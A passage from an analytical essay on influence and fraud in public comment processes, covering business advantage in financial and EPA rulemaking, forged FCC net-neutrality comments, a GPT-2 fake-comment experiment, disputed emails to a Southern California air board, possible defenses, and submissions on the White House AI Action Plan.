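Rich and less rich companies in the same industry can also want different things. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to limit debit card fees at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Smaller banks were exempt, but they feared that the limit would lower their fees too. Their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to make card networks set a separate rate for them, but the Federal Reserve did not. While working on the rule, officials had met individually with JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but not with any small bank. Carpenter and colleagues suggest the big banks' lobbying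 as one possible explanation.

### Why richer companies did better

Comments with more technical language shared more words with the final rule. Every ten additional finance terms were associated with about one more matching word, and each additional legal citation with about 14. A comment with 1,000 more finance terms than another would share only about 90 more words with the final rule, roughly one short paragraph. But the measure counts all words equally, and a paragraph that creates an exemption can be worth a great deal to a bank.

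To find out how much of the advantage of wealth came from better comments, the researchers used a method called mediation analysis. It splits the link between wealth and success into a part that runs through some third factor, here sophistication, and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form:

share explained = (*a* × *b*) / *total*

Here *a* is how many more technical terms a richer company uses than a poorer one, *b* is how many more matching words each term brings, and *total* is the whole gap in matching words between them. In the study, *b* is 0.09. If, for illustration, *a* were 400 and *total* were 50, sophistication would account for 36 of the 50 words, or 72 percent.

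Carpenter and colleagues ran a fuller version of this analysis on publicly traded companies, where the link between wealth and success was strongest. Technical sophistication accounted for much of the link and legal sophistication for a smaller share. Neither campaign donations nor lobbying spending explained a significant part of it. They concluded that limits on campaign donations would do little to reduce the advantage of wealth at this stage of rulemaking, and that paying for experts to help poorer groups write their comments might do more.

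This explanation holds only if sophisticated comments don't coincide with other forms of influence, which the researchers themselves doubt. A company that can afford expert lawyers can also afford to meet officials often and to sue. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research suggesting that organized groups send enormous comments partly to fill the record with material for later lawsuits. An agency might then adopt a company's wording because it fears losing in court, and the analysis would attribute the change to the quality of the comment.

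The measures also have problems. A long comment contains more finance terms and more phrases that could match the final rule, and the main regressions don't separate length from sophistication. The researchers also counted matches in the final rule's preamble, where the agency explains the rule and replies to comments, sometimes repeating an argument in order to reject it. When they read the top-scoring comments, they found that the agency had often changed its policy in response, but those comments were the most likely to reflect real changes. Steven Rashin, one of the eight researchers, had earlier studied thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between a commenter's resources and the changes it secured.

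### The same question outside finance

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, looked for a business advantage in more ordinary rules. It examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This effect was stronger when businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

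That last result may not conflict with the evidence that mass letters achieve little, because the Yackees studied rules that drew about 42 comments each on average, few of them likely to be copies. If businesses sent a large share of the comments on such a rule, many companies could have separately found the same problem, or nobody may have commented on the other side.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), the law professors Wagner, Barnes and Peters followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from before the proposal until after the final rule. Each rule set limits for one industry, such as boat building. The EPA had logged its contacts with outside groups, and law students sorted the entries by sender and date. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA averaged 84 informal contacts with industry per rule, such as letters, phone calls and meetings, and 86 more exchanges that followed its formal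 requests for information. It averaged nine contacts with state governments and 0.7 with public interest groups. The agency had no duty to keep these logs, so they are incomplete.

Once the EPA asked for comments, industry sent 81 percent of them and public interest groups 4 percent. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. After the comments came in, the EPA made an average of about 13 significant changes per rule, and 83 percent of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

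Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (correlation 0.56). This doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes, because a complicated rule might draw more comments from everybody and also need more revision. Rules with more public interest comments had more weakening changes too. Wagner and colleagues also assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and they could not tell large changes from small ones. The students' coding was unreliable in places, especially for changes that public interest groups wanted.

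Their figures on early contacts are stronger evidence, because counting logged letters and meetings takes little judgment. By the time most people could comment, regulated companies had often been talking to the EPA for years. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The largest AI developers had a similar opportunity in their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice.

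### Useful information and self-interest

Regulators have a practical reason to talk to companies first, since companies know things regulators don't. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its toxic air limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved. The EPA could not write those rules without asking the plants, so about half of its early contacts with industry came at its own request. An EPA official said that without early help from industry, the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Some political scientists compare this help to a subsidy, because companies do research that the agency would otherwise have to pay for or go without.

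On this view, the success of sophisticated comments is a sign that the system works. If a bank shows that a proposed definition would also ban a harmless kind of trade, the regulator should change the definition, however rich the bank is. But a company chooses which facts to send, and it has little reason to send the ones that hurt it.

In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies' letters serve the public purpose of a rule or the people who write them. They studied letters on 25 SEC rules about how companies are run, including executive pay, insider trading and shareholder votes. Managers and shareholders often want different things on these subjects, and the SEC is supposed to protect the shareholders. The researchers set aside more than 400,000 form letters and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to sort the remaining 6,621 letters by whether they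 favored managers or shareholders. Of the 327 letters from public companies, 96 percent favored managers, compared with about 29 percent of academics' letters and 23 percent of institutional investors' letters.

They then traced influence differently from Carpenter and colleagues. When the SEC changes a proposal, it explains why and cites the letters on each side in its footnotes. They identified 49 important changes and checked whether each cited letter had supported or opposed the change. For example, the SEC had proposed that executives wait 120 days before trading under a new stock-trading plan. Companies including Chevron and FedEx said that was too long, while labor unions and investor groups supported a long wait. The SEC cut the minimum to 90 days, so the companies' letters counted as successful and the unions' as unsuccessful. This method doesn't credit commenters when an agency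 repeats their arguments only to reject them.

Company letters did better than academics' letters, the comparison group, by about 0.35 changes per letter, counting changes in their favor minus changes against them, and received about 69 percent more citations. When Du and colleagues did not account for who sent the letters, more sophisticated letters did better, as in the Dodd-Frank study. Once they accounted for the type of sender, length still made a clear difference but sophistication did not. They suggest that the SEC gives more weight to certain senders, perhaps because those senders can sue it.

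The two studies suggest different remedies. If agencies respond to expertise, as Carpenter and colleagues think, helping poorer groups write better comments should narrow the gap. But if agencies respond to who sent the comment, a small charity with an excellent comment will still lose to a large company. The evidence doesn't settle this, partly because the studies measured sophistication differently. Carpenter and colleagues counted terms, and that count rises with length, while Du and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each letter from 1 to 10. Both results are consistent with an advantage for long comments. An agency could learn more by having staff judge the technical points without seeing who sent them.

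Du and colleagues also looked at share prices. The SEC cited some companies' letters in favor of managers when it made a change those companies wanted. Over the three days around the final rule, these companies' shares fell by about 0.7 percent compared with the market, while shares in the other companies that had written letters rose by about 0.7 percent. Investors apparently saw a win for managers as a loss for shareholders. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board were more likely to write letters, which fits this explanation.

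Investors might instead have been disappointed that the SEC didn't soften the rule further. In that case, these companies' shares should have fallen when the SEC proposed the rule and risen when the companies sent their letters. The prices moved the other way both times, but most of these moves were too small to rule out chance. Letters about corporate management rules are also especially likely to be self-serving, so the result may not carry over to rules on, say, the engineering of a boat factory.

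A self-serving comment can still be accurate. A company may give the SEC correct figures on the cost of a rule because its chief executive wants to trade sooner. Similarly, an AI developer may be the only source for what its model did in internal tests, but it benefits if the government decides not to test for something the model does badly. An evaluator can use the developer's data while checking them against other evidence, but the developer's technical knowledge gives it no special say in how much a harm matters.

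### How far business influence goes

Gabriel Scheffler argues in the law review article *Failure to Capture* (2020) that business does not control the rulemaking process. Several of the studies that find a business advantage also contain evidence for this view. Of the 49 important changes to the SEC's rules, 13 favored shareholders. Even the shortened waiting period made executives wait at least 90 days. Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA had issued 73 percent of its toxic air rules under court orders, after lawsuits, probably filed by public interest groups, over missed deadlines. Large industrial plants had faced almost no limits on these pollutants before 1990, so a rule that industry had weakened was still much stricter than what it replaced.

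Comparing the draft with the final rule can also exaggerate business influence if, as Shapiro suggested, agencies sometimes ask for more in the draft than they want. But it misses any influence companies had before the draft was written, and Krawiec and Wagner and colleagues found that industry dominated that stage most heavily. The final text doesn't show which error is larger.

Politicians can also limit interest groups' influence. Volcker and the senators behind the Volcker Rule kept meeting regulators after the law passed, and earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee found that interest groups had less influence on rules that Congress watched closely. But the rule's opponents in Congress also wrote to regulators, and politicians may stop paying attention before companies lose interest in the details.

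Laws and courts did much to restrain business in these cases. Congress had ordered the EPA to regulate toxic air pollution and the financial regulators to write the Volcker Rule, so companies could argue over the rules' contents but could not easily stop the agencies from issuing them. Companies also lobby over which subjects agencies take up, and a voluntary evaluator such as CAISI is more exposed to that lobbying because outside groups have no statutory deadline to enforce in court.

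## Forged comments at the FCC and AI-written comments in Southern California

Studies of who influences a rule usually assume that the person named on a comment sent it. That was false for about four in five comments on an FCC rule in 2017. In 2025, a regional air-quality board in Southern California rejected new rules on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. When the agency's staff contacted some of the named senders, three said they knew nothing about the emails. The FCC fraud happened before AI could write convincing letters in bulk, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the California emails. The main issue in both cases is whether people agreed to the use of their names, which is a separate question from who or what wrote the comments.

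### Fake comments on net neutrality

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet companies. In May 2017 its chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York attorney general's office investigated them for three years and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

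Broadband for America, an industry group that lists AT&T and Comcast as members, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents, the organizers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing, to find people who opposed net neutrality. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already had and reported that those people had agreed to join. One used details leaked in a data breach.

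The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But it criticized the organizers for hiding the industry's role and ignoring warning signs. According to MediaPost, these signs included complaints from people that someone was using their identities.

The penalties therefore fell on the contractors. Three of them, responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments, agreed in 2021 to pay over $4.4 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reported settlements with three more for a total of $615,000. Two of the first three had also deceived agencies and officials outside the FCC in the same way, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). One of the later three had made up more than half a million responses for other campaigns between 2017 and 2019.

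A 19-year-old college student in California filed more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality under invented names, probably taken from a website that generates them. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments in favor, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States. Together these make about 9.3 million fake comments for net neutrality, compared with 8.5 million against it. Some accounts give 9.3 million as the attorney general's total, but that figure matches only the fake comments in favor.

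### How the fakes came to light

Some of the forgeries were easy to spot. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes some of the signs. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. At least ten comments were filed under the name Elvis Presley. A consulting firm found that about a third of all the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains.

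Other forgers disguised their letters by swapping synonyms. As Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, explains, a program can split a sentence into eight pieces and store three versions of each piece. One letter might begin "I strongly", another "I want to" and a third "I'd like to". The number of possible sentences is then

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁸ = 6,561

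and a few such sentences in a row produce more letters than anyone would need. No two letters have to match word for word, but software that compares phrases can still find the pattern. The data scientist Jeff Kao used such software in 2017 and found that more than a million comments favoring repeal were probably fake, according to Fortune (2017).

Kao also found more than 17 million duplicates or near duplicates, but treated many of them as honest letter campaigns. The attorney general's much higher total suggests that most of the duplicates were forged. Kao's method could not detect this, because a form letter reads the same whether or not the person named on it agreed to send it. Investigators obtained the companies' internal documents, which showed who had paid for the fakes and how the contractors got the names.

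After removing the suspected fakes, Kao estimated that more than 99 percent of the unique comments written by people favored keeping net neutrality. That may be right for the docket, but people who write their own letters to the FCC are a self-selected group, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion. Early accounts also tended to attribute the fraud to one side. In 2019, Weiss described the machine-made comments as part of campaigns for repeal. Two years later, the attorney general reported the student's 7.7 million comments against repeal.

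### Whether the forgeries changed the FCC's decision

The FCC voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. In letters to senators who had asked for a delay (FCC 2018), Pai wrote that any false names had not affected the outcome. He argued that the commission did not decide by counting comments, and that its order neither relied on nor cited the short ones that only stated support or opposition. He said the commission also gave no comment extra weight because of who had sent it, so it had never asked commenters to prove their identity, which would have taken a "massive amount of resources".

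Pai was defending a decision he had led, but his claim is plausible. The studies of EPA rules found little sign that large numbers of form letters change a rule, and the two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments. The industry's documents also fit his claim, because they show that the organizers wanted to give "cover" to a chairman who already favored repeal, making his decision easier to defend. Cover is also a form of influence, but comparing the draft with the final order can't detect it.

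The letters to Congress may have mattered more, though nobody has measured their effect. Legislators have more reason than regulators to care how many constituents hold a view.

Pai's argument also leaves out the people whose names the contractors used. When they complained, the FCC invited them to file a statement in the public record. So the victims had to notice the forgery and correct it themselves, and anyone who searched the docket could find comments in their names supporting a policy they might oppose.

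### Weiss's experiment with machine-written comments

The people who forged comments to the FCC reused text, which made many of the comments traceable. In 2019 Max Weiss tested whether a forger could avoid this by having a language model write every comment from scratch. He ran the test on a federal website taking comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. Idaho had asked to require some recipients to work or report on their work.

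Weiss started with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on 18,896 real comments about similar proposals in 17 states. Weiss replaced the names of other states, cities and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

A simple program then filed them at random intervals over four days in October 2019. After 897 comments, the website seemed to block the laptop's internet address. The program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and filed the rest without trouble. The fakes made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the website received. Weiss had put a hidden code in each one and withdrew them all on the first business day after the comment period closed.

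To test whether people could spot the fakes, Weiss recruited paid volunteers online and kept the 108 who passed a short test with obvious examples. Each read 20 comments from a pool of 50 fake and 50 human ones. They labeled 49.63 percent correctly, about the same as chance. They usually labeled comments as human, so they recognized 67 percent of the human comments but only 31 percent of the machine-written ones.

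The test had weaknesses. Weiss hand-picked the best half of GPT-2's output, the comments in the survey were all under 500 characters, and readers spent about 13 seconds on each. An official who knew Medicaid well and took more time might have done better. But GPT-2 is primitive by current standards, and a forger today would not need to discard half of a model's output. Weiss estimated that the operation cost under $100, excluding the survey.

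The content of the comments is more worrying than their number. One was written as if by a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho, and another as if by a parent with diabetes who feared losing the family's insurance. An agency that ignores how many letters it gets will still pay attention to a credible first-hand report, and Weiss's program could invent such reports as easily as opinions. An AI evaluator that asked for reports of harmful chatbot behavior would be vulnerable to the same kind of fabrication.

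### The vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and electric models would have had to reach 90 percent of sales by 2036. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board rejected them seven to five.

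The board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it got more than 20,000 emails opposing this one, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, identified Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the organizer. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

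CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. If so, about 4 percent of them sent a message. Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff, including one that thanked the head of the staff for opposing a rule the district had written. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff also found several messages from a single CiviClick address that seemed to come from different people. This is suspicious but may be innocent, since advocacy platforms often send emails on behalf of people who have signed up.

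The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent them or allowed anyone else to do so. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they had no knowledge of the letters.

Three denials out of five is far too small a sample to conclude that 60 percent of the emails were forged. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They were probably not random. A person whose name a stranger had used might be angry enough to answer, while a genuine sender might see no reason to. On the other hand, nobody could reply from an address that a forger had invented. Some people forget a button they clicked months ago, so a denial doesn't always mean the email was forged.

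Between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were false, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had really sent theirs. The agency rightly called its check inconclusive. It could have learned much more by choosing people at random and following up by phone until it had, say, 100 replies. If 60 of those people had denied sending the email, the estimated share of false emails would have been between about 50 and 70 percent, though people who couldn't be reached could still have biased the estimate. Investigators could also ask CiviClick for its record of who agreed to what and when. Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had announced a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared in spring 2026.

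The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker still. The reprinted story's headline calls them AI-generated, but according to the story, it is "not clear how AI was deployed in the campaign". Clevinger later denied using AI for this campaign but confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalizing messages. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer, who had supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The agency examined language patterns and technical data in the emails without reaching a definite conclusion, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

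The emails' effect on the vote is also hard to measure. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink claimed in a sponsored article that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". Klink sells such campaigns, so that claim is partly advertising. The board also faced other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to Klink. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

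Still, one changed vote would have produced a tie, and the emails probably had a better chance of affecting the decision here than at the FCC or the EPA. The district's board includes local elected officials, who vote yes or no and may read 20,000 emails as a message from voters. FCC and EPA staff have to write hundreds of pages of reasons that a court may review.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules in a campaign run by Speak4, another firm that advertises AI. *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a June 2026 Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments AI may have written.

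### Why a false name and AI wording are different problems

An agency that screened out AI writing would miss most of the fraud in the FCC case, where the forgers mainly copied and pasted, and would exclude many honest commenters. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the consultants' report behind the law review article, treats fraudulent and computer-generated comments separately. A false name can harm the person it belongs to, break criminal law, and mislead the agency about who holds a view, for example by making a company's objection look like its neighbors' objection. Computer-written text raises the narrower legal question of whether software can be one of the "interested persons" whom the Administrative Procedure Act invites to comment.

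Suppose a security engineer who writes poor English sees an attack on an AI agent and asks a chatbot to turn some notes into a clear report. The engineer is real, the attack happened, and the agency can contact the engineer with questions. The chatbot has made the comment more useful, and may have helped someone who could not afford the expert drafting that persuades financial regulators. Now suppose a company files the same report under the names of 50 engineers who never saw it. The report may be well written and even true, but the agency will think that 50 people independently noticed the problem.

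AI adds its own problem by making it easy to invent false experiences. Whether a false name matters depends on what the comment contains. If the engineer's report includes steps for reproducing the attack, an evaluator can check it without knowing who sent it. If it only describes something the sender saw, its value depends on whether the sender exists and was there.

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, sees another problem even when the names are real. People used to need some effort to express an opinion to the government, which showed that they cared. If AI removes the effort, officials learn less from each message. Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and would make clear that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting laws. Cabaldon is right that effort shows how much people care, but form letters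 had already reduced the effort to a click. AI can also make it look as if 10,000 people each wrote their own letter, and an official who gives those letters more weight than signatures on a form letter will overestimate how strongly people feel.

### Defenses and their costs

An agency can check who sent a comment, its text or how it arrived. Each check fails to catch some of the forgeries described above and discourages some honest commenters.

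The simplest check on the sender is a confirmation message. The website sends a code to the email address or phone number on the form, and accepts the comment only after someone enters it. This would have made the contractors' fraud much harder, because when they used the real addresses of people they impersonated, the codes would have gone to those people. It would have done less to stop someone using invented names and disposable mailboxes. Weiss notes that a determined forger could also run a private email server or rent phone numbers in bulk, although that would leave a trail for investigators.

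Requiring people to confirm their comments takes away their anonymity and reduces the number of comments. Only 3 percent of the people the South Coast agency contacted replied. More people would surely respond to a code that arrives while they are still on the website, but an agency would have to test how many give up at that point.

Stricter identity checks, such as a password-protected account or proof of residence, would stop more forgers but also more honest people. Weiss thought accounts impractical for people who may comment once in their lives. Planning Magazine's experts suggested milder versions, such as asking for a ZIP code or letting people stay anonymous after the agency has verified them. One speaker in a discussion of fake comments, covered in Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020), said there are "very valid reasons" for not revealing one's identity. Anonymity would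 matter a lot to an AI evaluator, because an employee who knows that a developer's model behaves dangerously may be the most useful person to hear from and the least able to give a name.

Clustering software, the kind the EPA uses to group honest mass letters, checks the text of comments and requires no action from the commenter. It detects copies well and synonym swaps fairly well, but it would probably have missed most of Weiss's comments, which were all different. It can also look for patterns outside the text, such as thousands of comments in one second or many names behind one email address. But a forger can spread submissions over time, as Weiss's program did, and an honest advocacy group may send its supporters' letters from a single address. A suspicious cluster is therefore best treated as a reason to contact a sample of the senders.

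Labels let an agency keep a comment while warning readers about it. A label such as "one of 6,200 identical letters" is accurate and easy to apply. A label for AI writing is much harder to apply, since the agency must either trust commenters to declare it or guess. In Weiss's survey, people judged a third of the human comments to be machine-written. Typos, odd capital letters and leftover instructions such as "[Insert Comment Here]" seemed to mislead them. Mistaken labels would therefore most often be applied to people who write badly or use a template carelessly, while the best AI writing would go unlabeled.

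Agencies can also limit automated filing, usually with a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs as a quick first step, but warned that programmers find ways around each new version and that the puzzles are difficult for inexperienced users and people with some disabilities. CAPTCHAs are probably less effective now than in 2019, because AI agents have learned to use ordinary websites. Blocking internet addresses that send too many comments did not stop Weiss's program, and could shut out a church group sharing one connection. Blocking foreign addresses would exclude American soldiers abroad. None of these limits would stop a paid worker from filing forged letters by hand.

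Pai's policy of not counting comments is also a defense against forgery. A forger gains little by faking a majority if the agency has said in advance that numbers will not affect its decision, and has kept to that. The only drawback for commenters is that they lose the chance to show how many of them there are. The policy does not prevent people from inventing evidence or protect those whose names a forger uses.

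### The federal response

ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted its recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021. *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), an ACUS lawyer's account in The Regulatory Review, reports that everyone involved in the drafting condemned the use of stolen names but disagreed about honest mass campaigns. Some wanted agencies to discourage these campaigns, while others argued that the letters can show how willingly people will comply with a rule. Some also saw a use for comments written by software, which could find broken links and wrong legal citations in an agency's draft.

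ACUS recommended tools such as CAPTCHAs and software that removes duplicates, and asked agencies to explain how they treat each kind of comment and which kinds help them most. Its consultants had concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal regulation and that there was no evidence of widespread harm to actual rules. ProMarket (2021) presented this conclusion and the New York attorney general's alarm as nearly opposite views. But the consultants were asking whether rules had got worse, while the attorney general was asking whether companies had deceived people and used their names, which can happen even when the rules are little affected.

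In November 2024 the White House office that reviews regulations set out its own steps in a statement by its head, Richard Revesz. One agency had used software for removing duplicates to reduce 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, was using a CAPTCHA service, and the office was working on further checks. Revesz accepted that AI might help a newcomer write a comment. The only measure against false names in the statement was an informal group of officials who met to share advice. The statement did not bind the agencies.

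In June 2026 Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which was before a House committee on 22 July. The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments and, if they posted only a sample letter, state how many matching letters they had received. Within a year of the law's passage, each agency would need a policy on mass and computer-generated comments. Agencies could still give mass comments whatever weight they chose.

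The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substance" comes mainly from software, so a comment from the engineer who used a chatbot to tidy up notes should not count. But the bill would not require agencies to check that the person named on a comment sent it. A contractor's employee who typed in stolen names would pass the test, because the employee is human. The bill covers only comments on proposed rules. An AI evaluator is most likely to seek comments through a request for information, which the bill doesn't cover, so it would have to choose its own checks.

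## The 10,068 submissions on the White House AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House issued a request for information to collect ideas for its AI Action Plan, a list of steps it wanted federal agencies to take. Because it was not proposing a rule, it did not have to respond to the comments. The government published 10,068 of the submissions, and researchers at three organizations sorted them in different ways. Outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the White House decided, and see how much a summary of public comments depends on the person or software that writes it.

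### What the White House asked

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025. Two weeks later the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on behalf of the White House science office and gave people 37 days to reply. It asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and suggested about 20 topics, including chips, data centers, intellectual property, safety standards, and "risks, regulation and governance". It did not ask which risks the government should test AI models for. Each person or organization could send one response of up to 15 pages, with a name on it.

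The notice's wording favored some answers by giving the plan's purpose as sustaining America's "AI dominance" and keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. Anyone who wanted mandatory safety tests had to argue against that premise or make their case in terms the administration might like. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, but put it under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power. Nobody knows how many answers the wording changed. Most people wrote about copyright, which the notice mentioned only as "intellectual property" in a long list of topics, so the wording didn't stop them from raising their own concerns.

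The notice said officials would take comments "into consideration". The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) went further, quoting a science office official who looked forward to "incorporating" the public's ideas.

On 24 April NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, publicly posted the responses after removing duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive. It did not say how many it had removed. The EPA publishes the number of copies of each campaign letter, but for these submissions nobody outside the government can tell how many people sent the same text. In announcing the release, the White House mentioned comments on chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research, but not on copyright.

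### Who wrote in, and who raised evidence of risks

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions and put them in a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 submissions, or 93 percent, came from individuals. About 95 percent of those concerned copyright, and many described the effect of AI on artists. IFP judged more than 90 percent of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance. Around 40 percent were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym, so the government evidently did not enforce its rule about names.

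The copyright letters are evidence that many artists and their supporters were angry enough to write. They don't show how the whole public ranks AI's harms, because the writers selected themselves. They are also of limited use for choosing tests. An evaluator can check whether a model reproduces a protected novel. But most of these writers objected to companies training models on their work without permission, and testing the finished model can't settle whether that was fair.

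IFP found most of the policy detail in 721 submissions from organizations, which contained 4,784 recommendations. It sorted these into 20 topics, and a recommendation could belong to more than one. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations and evidence of risks had 605, about one in eight. The recommendations on risk evidence included standard sets of tests, outside auditors, incident reporting, research on how models work inside, and a well-funded group of government experts, such as the AI Safety Institute, to run evaluations. Most of them were about who should test and how. IFP's summary does not rank the dangers that organizations wanted tested.

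Companies building frontier models tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid risk evidence, ethics and civil rights. An evaluator that relied on them to volunteer risks would miss a lot. IFP didn't say which kind of organization raised risk evidence most, but it reported that think tanks concentrated on security and export controls, and advocacy groups on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property.

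Some submissions don't fit the general pattern. The AI developer Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build thorough national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. It also said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) proposed that the institute evaluate foreign models. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias, which are also tests for a risk. Software could easily classify that request under civil rights instead, and a reader who looked only at the 605 recommendations would miss it.

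### Why three analyses disagree

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify all 10,068. The model assigned each writer to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and chose up to two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" or "Public Interest AI". Carvão and colleagues concluded that industry wanted innovation and light regulation, while civil society wanted accountability and safeguards against harm.

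Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 submissions as unserious, off-topic or too vague, but IFP judged that more than 8,300 of the submissions from individuals had no substance. IFP was looking for proposals that an official could act on, whereas Carvão and colleagues would probably have kept an artist's two-line letter calling AI training theft, because it contains an opinion on policy.

The "Civil Society" group is also very mixed. The software put individuals, universities, charities, trade associations, and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo into this group, which made up 9,318 of the 9,583 submissions that remained. The group's totals therefore mostly reflect individuals writing about copyright, but the paper's account of civil society's views mainly quotes the few organizations whose submissions the researchers read by hand. The submissions also can't be a "representative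 snapshot" of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues called them, because the 10,068 submitters were volunteers.

Carvão and colleagues' instructions to the model also influenced the results. The researchers told it to classify a comment as "National Security Hawk" if it emphasized American leadership in international competition. The government's notice had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company that repeated the notice's language could end up in that category. They published the full instructions, so readers can see the problem.

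The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, excluded individuals and compared 755 comments from organizations with the finished plan. That total equals the 10,068 submissions minus the 9,313 that IFP counted as coming from individuals, but IFP counted 34 fewer organizations and doesn't explain why. The IAPP found that organizations were split on regulation, but that even those closer to the administration saw some need for guardrails. That sounds milder than the divide between industry and civil society in the Harvard paper. The difference may partly reflect wording, since a company that supports voluntary standards wants both guardrails and light regulation. The IAPP gives no counts for the trends it describes, so it's unclear how common each view was.

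### What the July plan said about testing

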